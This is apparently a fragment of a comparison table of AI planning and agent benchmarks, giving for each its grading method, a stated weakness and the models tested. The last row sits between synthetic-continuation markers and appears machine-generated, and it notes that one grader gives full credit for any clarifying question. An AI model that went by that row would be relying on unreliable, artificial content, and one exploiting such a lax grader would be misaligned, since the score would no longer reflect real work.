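| AdaPlanBench | LLM judges | disagree with people about violations on roughly one turn in ten | Gemini-3.1-Pro, DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
| TREK | rule script | facility lists may not match travellers' needs | GPT-5.6 |
| Ask2Decide | solver, with a simulated operator | the operator may not behave like a real one | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
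| Trip+ | separate checks for responses, requirements and preferences | gives full credit for asking, whatever the question | GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
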